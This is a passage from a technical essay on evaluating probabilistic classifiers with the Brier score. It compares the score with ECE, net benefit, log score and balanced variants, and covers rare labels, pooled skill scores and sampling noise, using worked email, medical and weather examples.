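| True risks | Base rate | Predictions | Median Brier score | Base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | Perfect | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | Off by up to 0.2 | 0.179 | 0.250 |
| More often near 0.5 | 50% | Perfect | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Smoking model | 26% | Perfect | 0.168 | 0.194 |
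| Osteoporosis model | 7% | Perfect | 0.054 | 0.065 |

Four of these five forecasters know every patient's risk exactly, but their scores range from 0.054 to 0.200. The score of 0.167 for evenly spread risks is the average of q(1 − q) over q from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

Comparing scores only between datasets with similar base rates, as some researchers recommend, isn't enough to rank classifiers. In both the second and third rows, half of the patients have the condition, but the forecaster who is off by up to 0.2 scores better than the perfect one. Skill scores don't solve the problem either, since the four perfect forecasters would get 0.33, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.17. Hoessly recommends comparing models only on the same population, with the base-rate forecast as a baseline.

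On the same cases, a lower expected score means the predictions are closer to the true probabilities. But the score penalizes errors in both directions equally, which may not suit the user. Hoessly repeats an example by Stephen Jewson, in which an event has a 10% chance. A forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.1, while a forecast of 0.25 has one of 0.1125. Many people would rather hear 25% than be told that the event can't happen. The log score also favors the forecast of 0.25, since the forecast of 0 has an infinite expected log score.

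The third belief, about calibration, fails in a similar way. With evenly spread risks, the median score was 0.176 both for predictions that were always 0.1 too high and for predictions that were 0.1 too high or too low at random. The average prediction was 0.095 above the observed frequency in the first simulation and equal to it in the second. Murphy's calibration term would be about 0.009 for the predictions that were always too high and about 0.001 for the others, whose errors mostly cancel among patients with the same prediction. The random errors instead raise the score by reducing resolution.

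The fourth belief fails when the true risks are all similar. When the risks clustered tightly around 0.5, perfect predictions beat the base-rate forecast by only 0.022. In small samples, they can even lose to it by chance, as they did in 6% of runs with 300 patients and risks between 0 and 0.2.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers who want to measure calibration separately usually report the ECE, the average absolute gap between probability and observed frequency across bins, weighted by the number of cases:

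ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |oₖ − pₖ|

For Kolassa's 64 forecasts, the ECE is 5/64 = 0.078, which means that the probabilities are off by about 8 percentage points on average. This makes the ECE easier to interpret than the calibration term, which averages the squares of the same gaps. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) uses this definition and reports the ECE next to the Brier score, on the grounds that the Brier score alone gives an incomplete picture of calibration.

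With more than two labels, most studies compute the ECE only for the label with the highest probability, comparing that probability with the share of correct answers. Lane points out that errors on different labels can then cancel out. A stricter version checks every one-versus-rest probability separately.

The ECE has the opposite weakness to the Brier score, because an uninformative classifier can get a perfect result. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives the example of always predicting the base rate, which has an ECE of 0 but no resolution. An honest forecaster may even do worse. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always saying 0.5 gives an ECE that shrinks towards 0 as the number of cases grows, while reporting the true probability of every case gives at least 1/3. This can happen if the true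 probabilities all differ, so that each case forms its own group, and all lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so that every outcome is at least 1/3 away from its forecast. The ECE is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, exploited this weakness. They took an image classifier that was right 85% of the time and measured its accuracy on 10,000 images. They then used that accuracy as the probability of every predicted label and divided the remaining probability equally among the other labels. On 40,000 new images, the ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, and the accuracy didn't change. A standard recalibration method, which adjusts all the probabilities with a single fitted parameter, reduced the ECE only to 0.026. Judged by accuracy and ECE alone, the trick would therefore look better than the standard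 method. The Brier score, here on the 0-to-2 scale, improved from 0.227 to 0.220 with the standard method but worsened to 0.275 with the trick. According to Chidambaram and Ge, several influential papers reported only accuracy and ECE or similar measures, including early work on the calibration of language models in question answering.

The trick would have shown up in the Brier score, but the score doesn't separate miscalibration from weak discrimination. The table adds a third classifier to the two from the beginning of the section. This one gives a probability of 0.89 or 0.11 and is right 89% of the time.

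| Classifier | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution term | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 or 0.01, right 90% of the time | 0.098 | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.09 |
| 0.89 or 0.11, right 89% of the time | 0.098 | 0 | 0.152 | 0 |

The last two classifiers have the same Brier score, but they suit different companies. A company with enough labelled emails could recalibrate the overconfident classifier by replacing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.01 with 0.10, which would lower its score to 0.090. The other classifier is already calibrated, so recalibrating it would not improve its score. A company that has to use the probabilities as they are may still prefer the calibrated classifier, even though it makes slightly more mistakes.

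Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that calibration measures shouldn't be used to compare classifiers. If one system has a lower calibration error and another makes fewer mistakes, they can't be ranked by those two numbers, but they can be ranked by the average of a proper score. Ferrer and Ramos would measure calibration only during development, to find out whether recalibration is worthwhile. They prefer to measure it by how much recalibration lowers the score, which is how Siegert interprets the calibration term. Chidambaram and Ge want papers to report both a proper score and a calibration measure derived from it.

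Both sides agree that the ECE shouldn't determine which classifier is better. Ferrer and Ramos seem right that the total is what matters if nobody can change the system and its users have many different thresholds. But readers of a published comparison often can recalibrate, and they can't tell from the total how much they would gain. Reporting the Brier score with its separate terms gives them both the total and the possible gain in the same units. The ECE is a reasonable addition for readers who want to know the size of the typical gap.

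### Which decisions the score stands for

Schervish's result, that a user's average loss over evenly spread thresholds is half the Brier score, also holds for a whole test set. Suppose that the company accepts an email as a refund request if its probability exceeds a threshold t. Let F(t) be the share of all emails that it wrongly accepts, and M(t) the share that it wrongly rejects. If a wrong acceptance costs t and a wrong rejection costs 1 − t, the average cost per email is

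C(t) = t × F(t) + (1 − t) × M(t)

At t = 0.95, for example, a wrongful refund costs 19 times as much as an unnecessary check by an employee. To average the cost over all thresholds, integrate C(t) from 0 to 1. An email without the label contributes ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2 and one with the label ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2, which are the two losses in Schervish's result. Averaging over the emails gives

∫₀¹ C(t) dt = ½ × Brier score

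so the Brier score is twice the average cost. The factor of two depends on how one scales the costs. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, let the two costs add up to 2 instead of 1, and their average is the Brier score itself. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use costs of t and 1 − t but leave out the factor.

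A deployed classifier usually has one threshold, and its cost there can be far from the average:

| Classifier | Cost at 0.5 | Cost at 0.95 | Average over all thresholds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 or 0.01, right 90% of the time | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.098 |
| 0.89 or 0.11, right 89% of the time | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.098 |

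At a threshold of 0.95, the overconfident classifier is the most expensive of the three. Out of 100 emails, it wrongly pays five refunds at a cost of 0.95 each and sends five genuine requests to an employee at 0.05 each, for a total of 5. The other two classifiers never reach the threshold, so the employee checks all 50 genuine requests, for a total of 2.5. The company would do better with a program that always outputs 0.5, even though that program's Brier score is two and a half times as high as the overconfident classifier's.

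Plotting the cost against the threshold shows such differences. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, recommend drawing this "Brier curve" together with the classifier's curve after recalibration. The area between the two curves is the calibration loss, and the plot shows at which thresholds the loss is largest.

The averaging argument also assumes that users take the probabilities at face value and set the threshold equal to their cost ratio. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that other ways of choosing thresholds lead to other measures. If users always apply the same threshold, whatever their costs, the average cost is the error rate. If they instead use their costs to decide what share of the cases to accept, the average cost depends only on how well the classifier ranks the cases. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this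 ranking as the chance that a random positive case gets a higher probability than a random negative one.

In one example, model A has an AUC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33, while model B has an AUC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.24. With thresholds equal to the cost ratio, B has the lower cost (0.231 against 0.328). With thresholds set by share, A has the lower cost (0.188 against 0.248). Model A ranks the cases better but its probabilities are poor, so the choice depends on whether the user needs to rely on the probabilities.

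### The clinical-utility critique

Medical statisticians have objected that the Brier score averages over many thresholds that no doctor would use. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, imagine a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes unnecessarily does relatively little harm. A surgeon might therefore operate whenever the risk of spread is at least 5%, which implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

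They compare tests by net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus a penalty for those treated unnecessarily:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t/(1 − t)

The sensitive test below detects 95% of cases but correctly gives a negative result for only 50% of healthy patients. The specific test has these numbers reversed. In the Brier scores, a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0.

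| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 0.80 | 0.158 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 |

The specific test has a better Brier score than the sensitive one, and even treating nobody scores better than treating everybody. Using the actual probability of disease after each test result brings the two tests' scores closer (0.117 and 0.139) but doesn't change their order. The tests have the same net benefit at a threshold of 20%, with the sensitive test better below it and the specific test better above. Since the Brier score averages over the whole range of thresholds, four fifths of its weight falls on those where the specific test is better.

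Miscalibrated models can cause the same problem. Assel and colleagues shifted a model's predictions up or down without changing how it ranked the patients. The version that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than the version that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154) but a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). The correctly calibrated version was best on both measures.

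*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) reports a problem similar to the Brier score's with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases found. In a cancer example where missing a case could be fatal, F1 was highest for a more specific test, while net benefit was highest for the most sensitive one.

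A general score suits a classifier whose users have unknown thresholds, because a developer who sells one model to thousands of companies can't calculate the cost at each company's threshold. Assel and colleagues accept this, and say they have used Brier scores themselves in the early stages of developing models. They object to using the score to choose a test for clinical use. For a classifier that detects refund requests, the developer can reasonably publish a Brier score, but a company that knows its threshold should calculate the cost at that threshold on its own emails.

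The Brier score gives all thresholds the same weight, which is a choice even when the users are unknown. The log score weights each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), so thresholds near 0 and 1 count more. *U-Calibration* (2023) points out that there are infinitely many proper scoring rules and no clear way to choose among them, and proposes judging a forecaster by its worst result across all the bounded ones.

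Averaging over thresholds also requires an assumption about how much is at stake. Millard and colleagues show that at any single threshold, net benefit and the cost that the Brier score averages always favor the same model. The two measures can disagree once averaged over thresholds, because the Brier score treats the costs of the two kinds of error as adding up to the same total for every user, so a company that handles $5 refunds counts as much as one that handles $1,000 refunds. Net benefit instead treats a missed case as equally bad for everyone. Neither assumption holds in general, and Millard and colleagues advise working out the costs for the decisions at hand.

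Flores and colleagues propose a compromise for users who know roughly where their threshold lies. They average the cost over only the plausible thresholds, from a to b. They raise every probability below a to a, lower every probability above b to b, and take the Brier score. They subtract the score that a perfect classifier would get with its probabilities adjusted the same way, and divide the difference by 2(b − a) to get the average cost. For thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99, the overconfident refund classifier has an average cost of 0.050, and the calibrated one 0.0275.

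They tested the idea on predictions of breast cancer, where guidelines disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They trained one model in the usual way and adjusted another for a threshold of 2%. The adjusted model had a much worse Brier score (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its average loss at thresholds from 1.66% to 3% was about 18% lower. The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores differences between probabilities on the same side of the range. If the range starts at 0.90, a classifier gets the same bounded score whether it gives an email 0.2 or 0.8.

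## What does the score hide when a label is rare?

A classifier that never detects a rare label can still get a Brier score close to 0. Suppose that 1% of a company's emails threaten legal action. A program that gives every email a probability of 0 is wrong about 1 in 100, so it scores 0.010. The base-rate forecast, which gives every email 0.01, scores 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Both scores look far better than the 0.098 of the overconfident refund classifier, which was right 90% of the time, but neither program detects any of the threats.

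Now suppose that the company tests a useful detector on 1,000 emails, ten of which are threats. The detector gives 0.8 to ten emails, eight of them threats, and 0.002 to the other 990, which include the two remaining threats. Its squared errors add up to

8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.998² + 988 × 0.002² = 3.596

and its Brier score is about 0.0036. That is only 0.0063 better than the base-rate forecast, and a table with two decimals would show 0.00 against 0.01. But even a perfect detector could gain only 0.0099, and this one gains nearly two thirds of that. Its skill score is 1 − 0.003596/0.0099, or about 0.64.

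More data wouldn't widen the gap. With a million emails and 10,000 threats in the same proportions, all three scores would be the same. (Having only a few positive cases also makes the scores noisy, but that is a separate problem.)

The skill score is easier to read than the Brier score, but it also weights all thresholds equally. A company that sets a low threshold for a rare and serious event therefore still has to calculate the loss from errors at that threshold.

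### Why prevalence changes the score

The Brier score is a weighted average of two errors, as Prati and Johari show. If d is the base rate, then

Brier score = d × (mean squared error over positives) + (1 − d) × (mean squared error over negatives)

For the detector, this is 0.01 × 0.231 + 0.99 × 0.0013 = 0.0036. Even if a classifier misjudges every threat completely, the threats add at most 0.01 to its score.

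The same formula explains why scores from a balanced test set don't carry over to a real inbox. Suppose an evaluator collects equal numbers of threats and other emails, and the detector treats each kind as before. Its score becomes 0.5 × 0.231 + 0.5 × 0.0013 = 0.116, about 32 times as high. Its probabilities are also no longer calibrated, since about 17% of the emails it gives a probability of 0.002 would now be threats.

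For classifiers with many labels, researchers often report a macro average, the plain mean over labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. This works for measures such as F1. But Prati and Johari prove that the Brier score is the same whether one averages over labels, over examples or over all pairs of the two, so macro-averaging gives rare labels no extra influence. If a classifier always forecasts each label's base rate, one label with a base rate of 50% adds more to the average score than 25 labels with a base rate of 1% combined.

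Other measures can also mislead when a label is rare. Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, reviewed 68 articles from 2019 and 2020. Of the 54 with imbalanced test sets, 50 used the AUC or accuracy as their main measure. The researchers then trained a neural network on two public collections of X-rays. On one, it seemed about equally good at detecting edema and effusion, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.89. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged images show the finding, was 0.05 for edema and 0.39 for effusion. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't show that most images flagged for a rare finding are false positives.

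### Pooling labels creates apparent skill

An evaluator with several labels might put all the probabilities into one list and calculate a single skill score. Suppose that half of all emails contain a question and 2% report a security problem. A program gives every email 0.5 for the first label and 0.02 for the second, so it has no skill on either label. Its average Brier score is (0.25 + 0.0196)/2 = 0.1348. In the combined list, the base rate is 0.26, and always predicting 0.26 would score 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. The program's pooled skill score is therefore 1 − 0.1348/0.1924, or about 0.30.

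The apparent skill comes from the resolution term. The program sorts the list into two groups with frequencies of 0.5 and 0.02, each 0.24 away from the pooled base rate, so the term is 0.24² = 0.0576. But the program has only told the two labels apart, and the evaluator already knew which was which.

Meteorologists have the same problem when they pool forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where forecasters know only each island's usual distribution of temperatures. One island's average is above zero and the other's is equally far below. They simulated 40,000 days of random forecasts for each island and calculated the skill at predicting temperatures above zero. The skill should have been 0, but it rose as the islands' averages moved apart. If each average is one standard deviation from zero,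 the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. Always forecasting these frequencies gives a pooled skill score of about 0.47.

Pooling also gives more weight to groups whose outcomes are more uncertain. In slides about their work, Hamill and Juras compare two places where the forecast chance of heavy rain was 5% and no heavy rain fell. At one place the usual frequency was also 5%, so the forecast had a skill score of 0. At the other the usual frequency was 25%, and the skill score was 0.96. The two scores average 0.48, but the pooled skill score is 0.923.

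Hamill and Juras propose two other ways to calculate a combined score. One replaces the single base rate in the reference forecast with each group's own base rate. The other calculates a skill score for each group and averages them. For the two email labels, with equal numbers of cases, the three methods give:

| Skill on the 50% label | Skill on the 2% label | Single base rate | Each label's own base rate | Average of the two skill scores |
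|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Using each label's own base rate removes the apparent skill, but the common label still dominates the result. Only the average treats the labels equally, but the skill score of a label with few positives is noisy, and one bad value can distort the average. For most purposes, a list of skill scores by label is more useful than any of the three.

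The effect can be large. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of forecasts of at least 5 mm of rain in the United States, using the equitable threat score, which measures the skill of yes-or-no forecasts. Pooling the whole country gave about 0.42, while averaging over areas with similar climates gave 0.28. They argue that even if the pooled number is correct relative to a pooled climate, it leads people to wrong conclusions, because the forecasts get credit for differences in climate that everyone knows about. It also makes real differences between forecasting models harder to see, since all of them get the same credit. They advise first checking that a forecast of each group's usual frequency gets a skill score of 0. This check is easy to add to the evaluation of a text classifier.

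The meaning of a pooled base rate is unclear when the questions are unrelated. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) discusses a tournament with hundreds of questions about elections, wars, markets and diseases. The share of questions for which "alternative A" came true means little if A is just the alternative the organizers listed first. But the calibration and resolution terms depend on which alternative is labeled A, so Merkle and Hartman average them over many orderings of the alternatives.

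Rewording a label can have the same effect. Suppose two labels each apply to 2% of emails, and a program always gives both a probability of 0.02. Its pooled skill score is 0. If the evaluator rewords one label as "does not report a security problem", the program gives that label 0.98 and the Brier score stays at 0.0196. But the pooled base rate rises to 0.5, which raises the skill score to 0.92.

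### Mixing rare and even-odds questions

Averaging raw Brier scores favors progress on the more uncertain questions, though it doesn't create apparent skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions that are as uncertain as a coin toss and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 0.5 for every coin toss, and scores 0.125. Another always gives 0.05 for the rare events but improves on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and wins with a lower score of about 0.099. If the test instead averaged the skill scores for the two groups of questions, the first forecaster would win by 0.5 to 0.2.

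Paleka and colleagues add that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to distinguish events with a 40% chance from those with a 60% chance, but this is true only for events rarer than about 1%. Correctly saying 0.4 and 0.6 instead of always 0.5 lowers the expected score by 0.01 per question, from 0.25 to 0.24. Perfect forecasts of events with a 5% chance lower it by 0.0475 compared with always saying 0.05.

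The raw average is reasonable if errors matter equally on every question, because a forecaster who gives the base rate for rare events is nearly right and can't improve much. But questions about rare events are often included because the events would be unusually harmful. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an earthquake above magnitude 9.3, which gets little weight in the raw average though few people would consider it so unimportant.

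### Jewson's objection and the log score

Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the score. His main example, which Hoessly repeated, is an event with a 10% chance, for which a forecast of 0 beats one of 0.25. Jewson calls the forecast of 0 a disaster, because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, and considers 0.25 merely inexact. In another example, the event has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and a forecast of 0 scores better than one of 1 in 400. He thinks people judge small probabilities by their ratios, whereas the Brier score uses their differences.

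The arithmetic is right, and a forecast of 0 beats any forecast that is more than twice the true probability. But the true probability beats both 0 and 0.25, because the Brier score is strictly proper, so the example doesn't give anyone a reason to report 0 when they believe 0.1. The example matters when nobody knows the true probability and a user must choose between two flawed forecasters.

The right choice then depends on the user's threshold. Someone who should act when the probability exceeds 0.05 would make the wrong decision by trusting the forecast of 0 and the right one by trusting 0.25. Someone with a threshold of 0.2 would make the wrong decision by trusting 0.25. The forecast of 0 misleads users with thresholds between 0 and 0.1, while 0.25 misleads those in the wider range between 0.1 and 0.25. Jewson's intuition fits events that are much worse to miss than to prepare for needlessly.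 But he is writing about users who don't yet know what decisions they will face, and for them it is less clear that low thresholds should count for more.

Jewson's alternative is the likelihood, the probability that the forecasts gave to everything that happened. Ranking forecasters by it is equivalent to ranking them by the log score. For an event with a 10% chance, the expected scores (with natural logarithms) are:

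| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 0.0998 | 0.692 |
| 0.01 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |
| 0.1 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.398 |

The log score is also much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities. If the threat detector gave its 990 low-scoring emails 0.02 instead of 0.002, its Brier score would rise by only 9%, from 0.0036 to 0.0039, and its skill score would still be 0.60. Its log score would rise by 69%, from 0.0194 to 0.0328. If the company's lawyer reads every email that scores above 0.01, she would have to read all 1,000 emails instead of ten.

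The weakness of the log score is that its penalty can be infinite. If a classifier gives one threat among a million emails a probability of 0, its average log score is infinite, no matter how good its other answers are. Jewson considers this fair because nobody can be completely certain. But a program may output 0 just because it rounds its probabilities, and the evaluator would then have to replace the 0 with some small number. Replacing it with 0.001 makes the penalty 6.9, and replacing it with 10⁻¹⁵ makes it 34.5, so the ranking of two classifiers can depend on this arbitrary choice.

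Wrong labels make this worse. Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster can get a better log score by keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1 than by reporting the true probabilities when some recorded outcomes are wrong. Rare labels are especially vulnerable. If 1% of emails are threats and annotators mislabel 1% of all emails at random, half of the recorded threats are mistakes. A perfect classifier would then have an infinite log score, a Brier score of 0.010 and a skill score of only 0.48. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

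The log score also depends on prevalence. Always forecasting the base rate gives a log score of 0.056 for threats and 0.69 for a label that applies to half of all emails. Comparing log scores across labels with different base rates therefore requires the same conversion into skill scores.

### Scoring positives and negatives separately

The stratified Brier score reports the two errors in the weighted average separately, one for cases where the label applies and one for the rest. In *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) found that trained classifiers systematically underestimate the probabilities of cases in the rarer class, even when their overall calibration looks good. They averaged many classifiers, each calibrated on a random sample with equal numbers of both classes, which greatly improved the results for the rarer class with little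 effect on overall calibration.

Prati and Johari prove that separate Brier scores for the positives and negatives stay the same when the base rate changes, provided that the classifier treats positive and negative cases as before. The separate scores also make it obvious that the program that always says 0 is useless, because its score over the positives is 1, the worst possible. Mosquera and colleagues add the two scores to get a "balanced" Brier score. In their X-ray experiment, the ordinary Brier score made the network look about equally good at all findings, while its scores over the positives were much worse for the rare ones.

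The score over the positives alone, however, rewards high probabilities whether or not they are accurate. It is the average of (1 − p)², so giving every email a probability of 1 yields a perfect score. An honest forecaster can't do well on it if the cases are hard to tell apart. For a 1% label, the base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.99² = 0.98 over the positives. A high score over the positives may therefore show only that the label is rare and hard to predict.

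This also complicates the finding about underestimation. The threat detector is almost perfectly calibrated, but it gives the ten actual threats an average probability of only 0.64. Any honest forecaster who is sometimes uncertain will give positive cases an average probability below 1. Showing real underestimation requires grouping cases by predicted probability, as in Murphy's calibration term, rather than by outcome.

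In *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) trained groups of decision trees on 36 imbalanced data sets, either with the natural class proportions or after rebalancing, which means removing common cases or adding rare ones. The rebalanced classifiers had significantly better Brier scores over the rare class. But reliability diagrams showed that these classifiers tended to overestimate the probability of the rare class, while those trained on natural proportions were well calibrated on 21 of the 36 data sets. Collell and colleagues conclude that the Brier score can be misleading because it favors extreme probabilities. That holds for the score over one class, but the ordinary Brier score over all cases would count the overestimates as errors.

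Adding the two scores doesn't solve the problem, because the sum isn't a proper scoring rule. Consider a case with true probability q when the base rate is d. The balanced score divides the errors on positives by the number of positives and the errors on negatives by the number of negatives, so the expected penalty for reporting p is proportional to

(q/d)(1 − p)² + ((1 − q)/(1 − d)) p²

which is smallest at

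p = (q/d) ÷ (q/d + (1 − q)/(1 − d))

If q equals d, both fractions are 1 and the best report is 0.5. With a base rate of 1%, a classifier therefore gets its best expected score on an email with a 1% chance of being a threat by reporting 0.5. The best report is 0.84 for an email with a 5% chance and 0.92 for one with a 10% chance. These are the probabilities that the emails would have if half of all emails were threats, so the balanced score is proper for an inbox with that mix but not for the real one.

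The table shows the effect on the 1,000 emails. The inflated detector is the original with its probabilities changed to the ones that are best for the balanced score. It reports 0.997 where the original reports 0.8, and 0.167 where the original reports 0.002.

| Classifier | Brier score | Over positives | Over negatives | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.0100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
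| Always 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Detector | 0.0036 | 0.231 | 0.001 | 0.232 |
| Inflated detector | 0.0309 | 0.139 | 0.030 | 0.169 |

Always predicting 0.5 gets a much better balanced score than the calibrated base-rate forecast. The inflated detector also beats the original on the balanced score, although it assigns a 17% threat probability to 990 emails, only two of which are threats. Its ordinary Brier score is about three times that of the program that always predicts 0.

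Mosquera and colleagues suggest that developers could also train classifiers on the balanced score. The formula above implies that such a classifier would learn inflated probabilities for rare labels. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) tested several corrections for class imbalance in simulations of medical prediction. In every scenario, the uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones. The corrected models overestimated patients' risks, and recalibrating them didn't always fix this.

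## What do a few examples per label do to the score and its terms?

A test set for a classifier with many labels may have only twenty or fifty examples of each. The Brier score from so few examples can be much too high or too low, but it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many random test sets equals the classifier's expected score. The calibration, resolution and uncertainty terms are both noisy and biased. With few examples, the calibration term is too high on average, even if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right.

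### How much the score varies by chance

A forecaster who knows the true probability of every case has an expected score of 1/6, or 0.167, if these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Hoessly's simulations. A case with true probability q scores (1 − q)² with probability q, and q² with probability 1 − q. The expected square of its score is therefore q(1 − q)⁴ + (1 − q)q⁴, which averages 1/15 over all values of q. The variance of one case's score is 1/15 − (1/6)² = 0.0389, so its standard deviation is 0.197, which is larger than the expected score.

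The standard deviation of the mean score (its standard error) is 0.197/√N. About 95% of test sets give a score within 1.96 standard errors of 0.167:

| Cases | Standard error | Range for 95% of test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.080 to 0.253 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.112 to 0.221 |
| 300 | 0.011 | 0.144 to 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.154 to 0.179 |

With 20 cases, a perfect forecaster will occasionally score worse than someone who always answers 0.5. Halving the range takes four times as many cases. (Two classifiers tested on the same cases share much of this noise, so the difference between their scores can be more precise than either score.)

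The noise also depends on how confident the classifier is. A classifier that always answers 0.5 scores exactly 0.25 on every test set, so its score has no noise. A calibrated classifier that attaches 0.90 to every answer has an expected score of 0.09, but the score on a single case has a standard deviation of 0.24, because a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. On 50 emails it makes about five mistakes, and each additional mistake raises the score by 0.016.

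An evaluator doesn't know the true probabilities, but can estimate the standard error from the test set. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, derive an exact expression for the variance, which amounts to

variance of the Brier score = (mean of (p − y)⁴ − Brier score²) ÷ N

*Appendix D Confidence Intervals*, in the documentation of METplus, a software package for checking weather forecasts, gives a formula for the score's confidence interval. For Kolassa's 64 forecasts, the mean fourth power of the errors is 0.0974 and the score is 0.1992, which squares to 0.0397. The standard error is therefore √((0.0974 − 0.0397)/64) = 0.030, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.26.

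### Rare labels and the skill score

For a rare label, the relative noise in the score depends much more on the number of positive cases than on the size of the test set. The threat detector from the previous section scored 0.0036 on 1,000 emails, ten of them threats. Four emails, the two missed threats and the two false alarms, account for 91% of that score. Its standard error is 0.0017, nearly half the score. Adding 9,000 ordinary emails to which the detector gives a threat probability of 0.002 would divide both the score and its standard error by about ten, so the relative noise would stay the same. Ten times as many emails with ten times as many threats would reduce the relative noise by a factor of about three.

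The skill score is just as fragile. The detector's was 0.64, but it would have been 0.54 if the detector had missed one more threat and 0.73 if it had missed one fewer. The number of threats also varies between samples. If 1% of all emails are threats, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain between 4 and 17 threats.

A smaller random sample of 100 emails has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). The base-rate forecast is then 0 for every email and gets a perfect Brier score of 0, so the skill score requires dividing by zero and is undefined. An evaluator could avoid this by taking the base rate of 1% from past records. The reference would then score 0.0001 on the sample, and a program that always forecasts 0 would get a perfect skill score of 1, even though it can't detect any of these emails.

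With exactly one threat among the 100 emails, the base-rate forecast has a Brier score of 0.0099. If the detector gives that threat a probability of 0.8 and every other email 0.002, its skill score is 0.96. If it gives the threat 0.002 too, its skill score is −0.01. A skill score based on one threat is almost no evidence of how the detector would do on the next one.

Bradley and colleagues found in simulations that it takes a few hundred forecasts to establish skill at predicting infrequent events. They also show that the skill score is biased when the base rate comes from the test set. Yates's formula for constant forecasts makes this easy to see. A forecaster who always gives the true base rate d, when the share of positives in the sample happens to be s, gets a skill score of

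−(s − d)² ÷ (s(1 − s))

which is never positive. Suppose that d is 0.1 and the sample has 20 emails. With two positives the skill score is 0, with one it is −0.05, and with four it is −0.06. The forecaster looks slightly worse than useless because the reference forecast already uses the outcomes of the sample.

### Why small groups inflate the terms

The calibration term compares each predicted probability with an observed frequency, and a frequency based on a few cases is itself noisy. Suppose that a bin has nₖ cases, that the classifier gives all of them the probability pₖ, and that the label truly applies with probability qₖ. The observed frequency oₖ varies around qₖ with variance qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ. The expected squared gap is therefore

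E(oₖ − pₖ)² = (qₖ − pₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ

The first part is real miscalibration and the second is noise. Squaring prevents the noise from averaging out, since a frequency that is too high by chance adds to the term just as one that is too low does. The calibration term weights each bin by nₖ/N, which cancels the nₖ in the noise. Adding up the bins gives

inflation of the calibration term = (1/N) × Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ)

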